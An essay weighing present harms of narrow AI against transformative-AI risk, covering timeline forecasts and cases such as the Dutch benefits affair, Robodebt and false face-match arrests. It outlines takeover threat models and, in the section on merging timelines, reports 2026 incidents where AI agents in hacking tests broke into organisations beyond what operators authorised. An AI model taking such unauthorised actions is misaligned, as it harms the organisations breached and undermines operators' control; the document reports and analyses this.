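# Whether to put transformative AI or the harms of narrow AI systems first when the timing of both is uncertain

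## The two kinds of harm and what it means to put one first

People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers should get money and effort first. Some put first the harms that AI systems already cause, such as false accusations of fraud. Others put first the harms from far more capable systems that do not exist yet, which they fear could take control of the future away from humanity. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but funders and legislatures still have to set priorities, and the sensible choice may depend on whether the systems arrive in 2029 or 2060.

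These more capable systems are usually called transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) offers several markers for it, such as AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. A reader objected that these markers are vague and that one could be met without the others. Ord agreed, but he had no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If forecasters used the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, they would argue about the last 1%, and they would still have to work out how that year relates to the one that matters for planning, such as the deadline for making AI safe. Ord's reasoning seems right for planning, but with such loose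 markers, two people who give different dates may have different events in mind.

Two of those markers are also examples of harm. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a route to the first in which competing organisations hand more and more productive, managerial and military functions to AI systems, the systems turn out to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and people end up marginalised or extinct. This is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The other marker, mass unemployability, could happen even with AI that does exactly what its owners want, and people might recover from it.

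Narrow-system harm is harm from an AI system that people build or use for a limited task. Brauner and Chan give two examples. In one, the Dutch tax administration relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. In the other, a health system meant to give care according to need, but its algorithm estimated need from past spending. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. "Narrow" describes the task, not the size of the harm. Harm from a general chatbot also counts if an employer uses the chatbot only to sort job applications.

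### What people are ranking

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. Researchers and legislative time are also scarce, and some of these resources are harder to reallocate than others. A foundation can easily move a tenth of its grants from one problem to another, but a researcher who has spent years auditing credit scores cannot start work on the inner workings of large models next month. A parliament that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years. People disagree about whether the total amount of public attention is even fixed.

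In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give examples of two of these, money and legislative influence. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American funder, directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellowship from the same funder that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether that access changed any law.

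"First" is also ambiguous, since it can mean getting a larger share of the budget or being dealt with sooner. A funder who thinks transformative AI is the bigger problem could still spend this year's money on a cheap fix for a welfare algorithm and turn to transformative AI next year.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Many writers call narrow-system harms "near-term" and the dangers of transformative AI "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these words bundle together four separate choices:

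- Capabilities: whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to stay with problems that people understand fairly well or take on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to look at impacts of every size or mainly at the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and they do not always align. Present-day algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, in which case the capability is near but the impact is distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research roughly in this area because others had neglected it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds a case that fits the two-way split poorly, an existential catastrophe that builds up through a series of smaller, connected disruptions rather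 than a single decisive event. Someone working on the early disruptions would be studying a near-term subject for a long-term reason.

The label "long-term" has also become outdated as forecasts have shortened. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He proposed that people stop calling transformative AI "long-term", since leading experts think it may happen this decade.

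Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret certainty and extremity as motives for prioritizing a harm. These motives conflict because the largest harms are mostly the ones people understand least. Priorities also depend on other beliefs. A person who thinks we owe most to the worst-off will probably work on social justice whatever the odds of a distant catastrophe. Someone who expects sudden progress in AI will feel more urgency about advanced systems than someone who expects gradual progress. Some people doubt that useful work on advanced AI is possible yet. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

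An exchange in 2016 shows what happens when people argue about dates without stating these other beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI far smarter than humans could destroy humanity. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, answered with a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked 193 fellows of the field's main American association a single question, when we will achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

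That November, Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey question had not mentioned a threat. Russell added that he had ticked "more than 25 years" himself while being worried. They also quoted Bostrom's disclaimer that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Bostrom thought that the experts in his own surveys had put too little probability on late dates. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal insult and repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not address the point about dates.

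Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two men really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem already. That is persuasive, but Etzioni's survey is still relevant to when work should begin. A threat forty years off can be as real as one four years off, but it leaves more time to start work on it.

### Three positions

Loi and colleagues argue for putting present harms first. They state that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and is open to forecasting methods, but they reject making artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad, human-like abilities) the sole focus of policy. They object that people discuss AGI as if its arrival were settled, so the public debates how to align it and never whether to build it. They also distrust calculations that multiply a guessed probability by an enormous loss, because the result can override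 the rights of people alive now. Their most interesting argument accepts the concern for humanity's survival. They argue that rights violations erode democracy, and that a society with a weakened democracy cannot coordinate to deal with existential threats. They consider this pathway about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they concede that the suspected bias against such long causal chains needs empirical study.

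The case for putting transformative AI first usually starts from one sentence in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed along with many academics. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that institutions have to exist before the danger does, noting that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. The sentence ranks AI extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention harm from narrow systems, though the press release around it calls it crucial to address harms that people already feel. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Hendrycks said only that it would be reckless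 to prioritise present harms exclusively. A ranking of the two kinds of harm has to come from individual signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Häggström quotes him as considering replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though those "need to be confronted urgently".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the word "priority". They reserved it for the most important and most urgent problems humanity faces, and doubted that extinction from AI qualified. Urgency is the harder criterion to meet when arguing for putting transformative AI first, because an uncertain date weakens the case for urgency, however large the possible loss.

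Some people reject the choice between the two. Baum (2016) named measures that would serve both sides: a professional norm of building AI for society's benefit, technical research on side effects, and closer links between governments and computer scientists. He pointed out that both near-term and future machines could cause damage while pursuing some other goal. A military drone must not kill civilians, and a stock-trading superintelligence must not attack people. In 2023, Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement, called the choice a false dichotomy. They traced both kinds of harm to engineers not knowing how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and to competition that rewards firms for releasing products early while few rules hold them to account. Their remedies include independent audits and public oversight of computing power.

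This third position holds to the extent that the remedies overlap. A strong audit regime could plausibly both protect people from the kind of harm the Dutch families suffered and catch an AI system that evades human control. But compensating the families who have already lost money helps only them, and research on controlling a superintelligence does little for a patient misjudged by a hospital algorithm. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Where they do, someone still has to divide the budget between them.

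### The dispute from 2016 to 2026

Baum wrote in the year the dispute took its familiar form. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had just called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum could still describe the other side as people worried about machines that might be decades or centuries away.

The argument grew much louder in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when two open letters on extreme AI risk drew heavy press coverage. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group critical of the large AI companies, replied that the harms were "real and present" and came from the people and corporations deploying automated systems. Looking back in 2024, Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, the field that mostly studies present harms, and rarely from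 AI safety, which concentrates on existential risk. He had expected to find such calls from both sides. He says he sympathizes with the safety side, so his impression needs to be checked.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety published up to July 2025 and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. Only 32 papers showed radical confrontation, which was more than four times as common in ethics (1.48%) as in safety (0.34%). They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which mostly means that a paper kept to its own topic, such as robustness. The scores are less precise than the decimals suggest. When the researchers first checked the model's scores against their own, agreement was only moderate to fair, and it improved after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. Even so, open conflict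 seems to involve a small number of people, while most researchers work on their own subject.

The dispute returned to public view in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

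Critics replied quickly. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blind belief in such claims would hide economic and social disruption. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, found it more sensible to worry about cybersecurity and privacy than about extinction, whose probability and path remain deeply uncertain, and repeated Ng's line about Mars. An essay in Prospect listed job losses, disinformation and the power of the AI industry itself, none of which requires a machine able to eliminate humanity. In October, Alexander (2026) responded to the suspicion that companies issue the warnings to distract from present harms, arguing in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with no company ties are just as worried. This is a good answer about motives, but even sincere warnings can take attention from other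 subjects.

The critics' arguments changed over ten years. Etzioni had said that superintelligence was too far off to matter. By 2026, people warning about it were naming dates within a decade, and their critics mostly objected that the forecasts were uncertain or, as in the Prospect essay, objected to how the industry frames the debate.

### The judgement behind a ranking

Anyone who puts one kind of harm first has taken a view, perhaps without noticing, on four matters. The first is how likely the harm is and when it would come. For transformative AI, this requires an AI timeline, a forecast best given as a spread of probabilities over years. The second is how large the loss would be, which is multiplied by its probability to give the expected loss. The third is how much less, if at all, a harm should count because it comes later. The fourth is the avertable share, the fraction of the expected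 loss that work done now would prevent. This share can change which harm comes first, because money spent this year on an enormous loss does little good if nobody can yet do anything about it. Loi and colleagues would add that violations of basic rights do not belong in such a multiplication at all.

In an invented example, a public body has 100 units to spend on AI problems and measures losses in the same units. Narrow systems cause a loss (F) of 10 units every year. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, and each year until it does, there is a 6% chance (h) that it arrives. The chance that it arrives in the first year is therefore 6%, and the chance that it arrives in the second is 6% of the remaining 94%, or about 5.6%. If it arrives, there is a 5% chance (p) that it causes a catastrophe, which would be a single loss (L) of 10,000 units.

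All these numbers are illustrative. L equals a thousand years of F, which some readers will find absurdly high and anyone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent will find absurdly low. The case also doesn't specify what the 100 units can achieve. If they would lower p from 5% to 4.9%, the expected loss on arrival would fall by 10 units, as much as a year of harm from narrow systems. The body could check a claim about welfare algorithms by counting wrongful accusations before and after, but it has no comparable way to check whether p is now 4.9%.

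## When each kind of harm is expected

The 6% yearly chance of arrival in the invented example is close to a real forecast. Ord gives even odds that transformative AI arrives by 2038, 12 years after he published the estimate, and a constant chance of about 6% a year reaches even odds in roughly that time. Other published midpoints range from 2027 to 2098, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting the dates of different events.

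### What the forecasters are dating

Forecasts of AI timelines can shift by half a century depending on how the question is worded. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies. The trend is more informative than any single date. The answer to the first question moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

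Ord forecasts when AI will meet two of his markers together, the ability to take over and a doubled rate of technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. He still gave 2038 in a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Wiblin, though he said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will match the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reports that Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, his median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Such a system could exist well before Ord's threshold is met. Ord compares it to a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience for senior jobs, and guesses that gaining that experience could take from six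 months to 20 years, depending on the job. That delay matters for economic change, but it is less clear that an AI would need a career's worth of experience to seize power.

The latest of the 2026 forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that beats an expert in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The median date was 2050. According to the Institute's June report, that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median later than that.

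In July 2026, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a fixed list of tests, including a robotic assembly task. According to the newsletter Multiplier, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at roughly 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031.

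The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes dates for a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

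In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the first of these from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted a large weakness in their original method, which extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows what task length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

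### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

The group then moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In the distribution that Ord described in March, Kokotajlo had given a nearly identical milestone a 27% chance of arriving by 2028.

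The main cause was a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined benchmark index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI doing research work. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In Kokotajlo's version of their model three months earlier, that had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

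Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute was not growing any faster, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so the requirement rises to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff had told METR informally that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

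Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But several of those methods start from figures about the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

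Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's earlier trend would predict. Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, so both findings may be correct if progress differs between companies. Progress may also differ between kinds of work, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace was for well-specified tasks and Naam objects that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark.

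Arvind Narayanan, who criticized the word "priority" in the 2023 extinction statement, doubts the later steps of the argument. In a note about an earlier Anthropic chart of how much research work AI was doing, he argued that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but they still need people, and the benefit to users is uncertain. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task.

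The blogger thezvi takes a position between these in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Track records give some reason to lean towards earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is too late. Still, 18 months of benchmark results can't show who is right about an event that may be decades off, and company leaders have other reasons to name early dates. Demis Hassabis,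 who runs Google DeepMind, moved his estimate from "five to 10 years" in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention.

The November evidence should move some probability towards the next two years. It is a poor basis for near-certainty about 2027, because the strongest part is secret and the public data from two other large companies doesn't match it.

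### Why Ord recommends broad timelines

Ord advises holding a broad distribution, which spreads probability over many years, instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people with different expertise disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. His second is that many of these people are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines, but in March he gave a 10% chance that his milestone was more than 25 years away.

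The first reason, disagreement between experts, justifies a broad distribution only to the extent that the experts are answering the same question. In the AI Impacts survey, the answers to two similar questions were far apart. This objection doesn't apply to the second reason, which concerns one person's uncertainty about one milestone.

People often miss that uncertainty because forecasters tend to report a single number. In Kokotajlo's March distribution, the mode (the most likely single year) was 2028, and the median (the year by which arrival is as likely as not) was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, stretched past 2050. A reader who saw these figures reported separately might think they came from three experts with very different expectations.

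The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution is lopsided. Arrival can't happen in the past, but it can be delayed almost indefinitely, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by his most likely year, so he thought that year would probably pass without it.

Ord also divided the same distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

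Ord thinks that in much of the public argument, people who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world in a few years, and more conservative people reply that 10 or 20 years is more likely. Both claims are true under his own probability distribution for when this will happen.

### Turning a distribution into a yearly chance

A budget calculation is easier with a constant annual chance of arrival, h, than with a curve. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived after n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ, which equals one half at the median. Ord's median is 12 years away, so (1 − h)¹² = 0.5 and h is 5.6%, rounded to 6% in the running example.

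The same calculation shows how much is at stake in the choice of forecaster:

| Forecast | Event | Date | Yearly chance if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 | 16% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by October 2032 | 11% |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 | 6% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | 4% |
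| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | about 40% by 2050 | 2% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | 1% |

The AI Futures Project's November forecast would be far above all of these, because a 35–65% chance before 2028 works out to roughly 30–60% a year.

A constant annual chance of transformative AI arriving fits Ord's median but not the rest of his distribution. At 6% a year, the chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6%, while Ord's estimate is about 20%. The fit is worse for long timelines, where a constant 6% gives a 0.2% chance that it takes more than a century and Ord gives 10%.

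Ord's figures imply that the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving rises and then falls. It averages about 3.5% over the first three years, 5.7% over the next two, and 6.5% from the fifth year to the twelfth, then drops below 2%. These rates are approximate because his figures are round. The chance is lower at first because some of the necessary advances probably haven't happened yet. It falls later because, if 2038 passes without transformative AI, the problem is more likely to be very hard. The running example therefore overstates the danger in the next few years and understates how long the wait could be.

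The yearly chance, h, also depends on what people do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026. If companies or governments do slow development, h should fall, but that would not mean the earlier forecast was wrong.

### Which narrow-system harms are present and which are predicted

Some of the harm from narrow systems is already happening, so nobody needs to forecast when it will start. Past examples include the false fraud accusations in the Netherlands and the biased estimates of patients' needs. It is still uncertain how much similar harm has gone unnoticed and whether the total is rising.

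Some harms are likely to grow as organisations give AI more to do. Narayanan notes that software companies are still learning how heavy use of AI harms code quality and long-term maintenance and burns out staff. Security failures are also likely to do more harm, since an AI system with access to a company's files and accounts can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Total errors can rise even as the systems improve. If errors per decision halve while the number of decisions quadruples, the number of errors doubles.

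Other harms are as speculative as some forecasts of transformative AI. Ord imagines that by 2035 AI may have caused double-digit unemployment. Narayanan suspects that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas, which would slow science, but he thinks it is too early to tell. Anyone who puts narrow systems first because their harms are certain can't count these harms without relying on forecasts too.

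The totals in incident databases, public lists of reported cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, can rise even when harm does not, because the databases draw heavily on news coverage. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year. If the press reports 5% of them one year and 10% the next, a database will list 50 and then 100. A famous new product or a new disclosure law could easily increase reporting that much.

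Incident counts can also be too low. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and a firm that finds a fault in its own system has little reason to publicise it. Cases can surface long after the harm, which makes the latest year look better than it was. A scandal also counts as one entry whether it hurt one person or, as in the Netherlands, tens of thousands of families. A rising count is therefore decent evidence that people are noticing more AI failures, but weak evidence about the amount of harm. Researchers would learn more by auditing a fixed sample of systems every year or calculating errors per decision.

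So nobody can say with confidence whether narrow-system harm (F) in the running example should stay at 10 units a year. If it grew by 20% a year, it would reach about 25 units after five years.

### Where the two timelines merge

The two kinds of harm became harder to distinguish in 2026, when AI agents, general-purpose systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. According to the Indian Express, governments and companies are still struggling to deal with the security risks these incidents exposed.

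By the definition used so far, these are narrow-system harms, because people had set the agents a limited task and the damage fell on particular organisations. They also resemble what people who worry about transformative AI have long predicted, which is that a capable system would pursue its task by means nobody authorised. The same event can therefore appear in an incident database and in an argument about existential risk, and it is counted twice if each side uses it to support its own budget.

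The incidents show that present agents can get past the limits their operators intended, and that the operators may find out late. But they don't show that AI could take over from humanity or that it is doubling the pace of technological progress, which are the events Ord is trying to date. Developers who put agents in a hacking test already thought the agents might be able to hack, but had not planned for where they would use that ability. Cotra considers METR's report on Anthropic a much bigger update about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face.

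In the running example, the damage belongs in F. The incidents also bear on the future, but more on the chance of catastrophe once transformative AI arrives (p) than on the yearly chance of arrival (h), because they are better evidence of how well developers control their systems than of how soon much more capable systems will exist.

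## What delay costs people already harmed by narrow systems

In the running example, narrow systems cause 10 units of harm a year. No realistic fix would prevent all of that harm, so postponing work on it for five years would add less than 50 units. If the best available fix would prevent 3 units a year, the delay would add 15 units, or about 22 if the harm grows by 20% a year.

That calculation covers only the loss that recurs each year, and it assumes that someone can make up for a loss later, which is often impossible. A government can refund a false debt with interest, but it can't give back months in jail or a childhood spent in poverty.

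A faulty system also gets harder to remove the longer it runs. An agency signs a contract for several years, reassigns the staff who used to do the work by hand, and stores the system's results in records that later decisions rely on. After that, switching the system off costs the agency more than not buying it would have.

Delay also deprives regulators of practice. Inspectors and courts get better by handling cases, so a regulator that starts in 2030 will make the beginner's mistakes it could have made in 2026. The EU lost some of this practice when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Because bad rules can become entrenched, this is a stronger argument for starting early than for settling every detail early.

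### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

One of the first warnings came in March 2017 from Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the Dutch tax administration. She advised her superiors that they had wronged a group of parents by stopping their childcare benefit and should pay compensation. They did not follow her advice, and the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the same conduct that August. The system did not stop on a single date, but an important change came in October 2019, when the highest administrative court gave up its all-or-nothing reading of the law. Under that reading, a family that could not account for a small part of its childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

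Machine learning contributed to the affair because a model trained on past applications helped select which applications officials checked. But officials and a harsh law turned high risk scores into ruinous debts, so a more accurate model alone would not have prevented the affair.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, gives the cost of redress up to then as about €6.9 billion and the expected total as no more than €11.6 billion. Spending so far works out at about €158,000 per recognised parent, nearly four times the roughly €40,400 that the average recognised parent received after a full assessment. Not all of the difference is bureaucracy, because redress also includes debt relief, further damages, and separate schemes for children, former partners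 and bereaved relatives (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

Compensation has been slow. Officials at first turned down 14,805 parents whom they later recognised, about a third of the total. Courts set the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed further damages, and the office had dealt with 3,300 of them. The office had to invent its procedures while tens of thousands of people waited, so it was probably bound to make many such mistakes.

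Members of the Dutch parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, and the government replied that it could not give a number. It had already conceded in February that for some parents and children, no sum of money can fully make up for what happened.

These figures give a good idea of what it costs to repair the damage, but only a poor one of what each extra year added. The Tweede Kamer answers count recognised victims without separating them by year, so they don't show how many parents the tax administration harmed after Palmen's warning.

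### Robodebt

The yearly cost is much clearer in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was simple automation without machine learning. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* explains that an algorithm looked for overpaid benefits by averaging a person's income across fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand money back for those fortnights.

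The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The Prime Minister's party replaced those ministers in office, so it has a motive to be harsh. But the royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, was harsh too, calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to The Independent.

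By then it had affected more than 440,000 people according to the BBC, or more than 500,000 according to the Prime Minister of Australia. Many were among the country's poorest, and the inquiry heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

The Independent puts total redress for robodebt at about A$2.4 billion. Of that, A$1.76 billion is debts that the government cancelled or refunded. Beyond those debts, The Conversation lists A$112 million in interest from a 2020 settlement and A$475 million from a second settlement in 2025. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* adds A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The government had hoped to save about A$1.7 billion, but it reversed slightly more than that in debts and owed up to about A$660 million on top.

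Those planned savings probably made the scheme harder to stop, because a minister who ended it would have had to explain a budget shortfall as well as admit a mistake.

If the 440,000 people and the A$1.76 billion were spread evenly over the four years from 2016 to 2019, each year of delay affected about 110,000 people and produced A$440 million in debts that the government later had to reverse. The actual figures will have varied by year because officials ran several versions of the scheme. Even so, few if any cases allow a better estimate of the harm from delay.

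The delay has continued since the scheme ended. The Federal Court approved the second settlement only in June 2026. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but Services Australia expects to make the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. A person with a complicated claim may therefore wait more than a decade after receiving a false debt.

### Wrongful arrests after false face matches

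Face recognition software uses machine learning to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with a large collection of faces, and it returns the most similar ones. It can return a similar face even if the suspect isn't in the collection, so police are supposed to look for other evidence before they arrest anyone.

American police had clear warnings at least five years ago. An April 2021 news article copied on techyes reported that Detroit's police department had admitted to "sloppy investigative work" in arresting Robert Williams after a false match. It also reported that a second man, Michael Oliver, had sued the department over another false match. The AI Incident Database records that the city later settled with Williams for US$300,000.

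Police elsewhere kept making the same mistake. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had no connection to. Prosecutors dropped the charges 163 days later, and according to her lawsuit she had by then lost her home, her car and her belongings. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, reports her allegation that police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had received the same match. They declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News. If that account is right, police could have avoided the harm without better software and for almost no money.

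Some victims have lost even more time. Christopher Gatlin spent over 16 months in jail, according to the AI Incident Database. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes Ms. Williams, who lost her job because of her arrest and is still trying to recover five years later.

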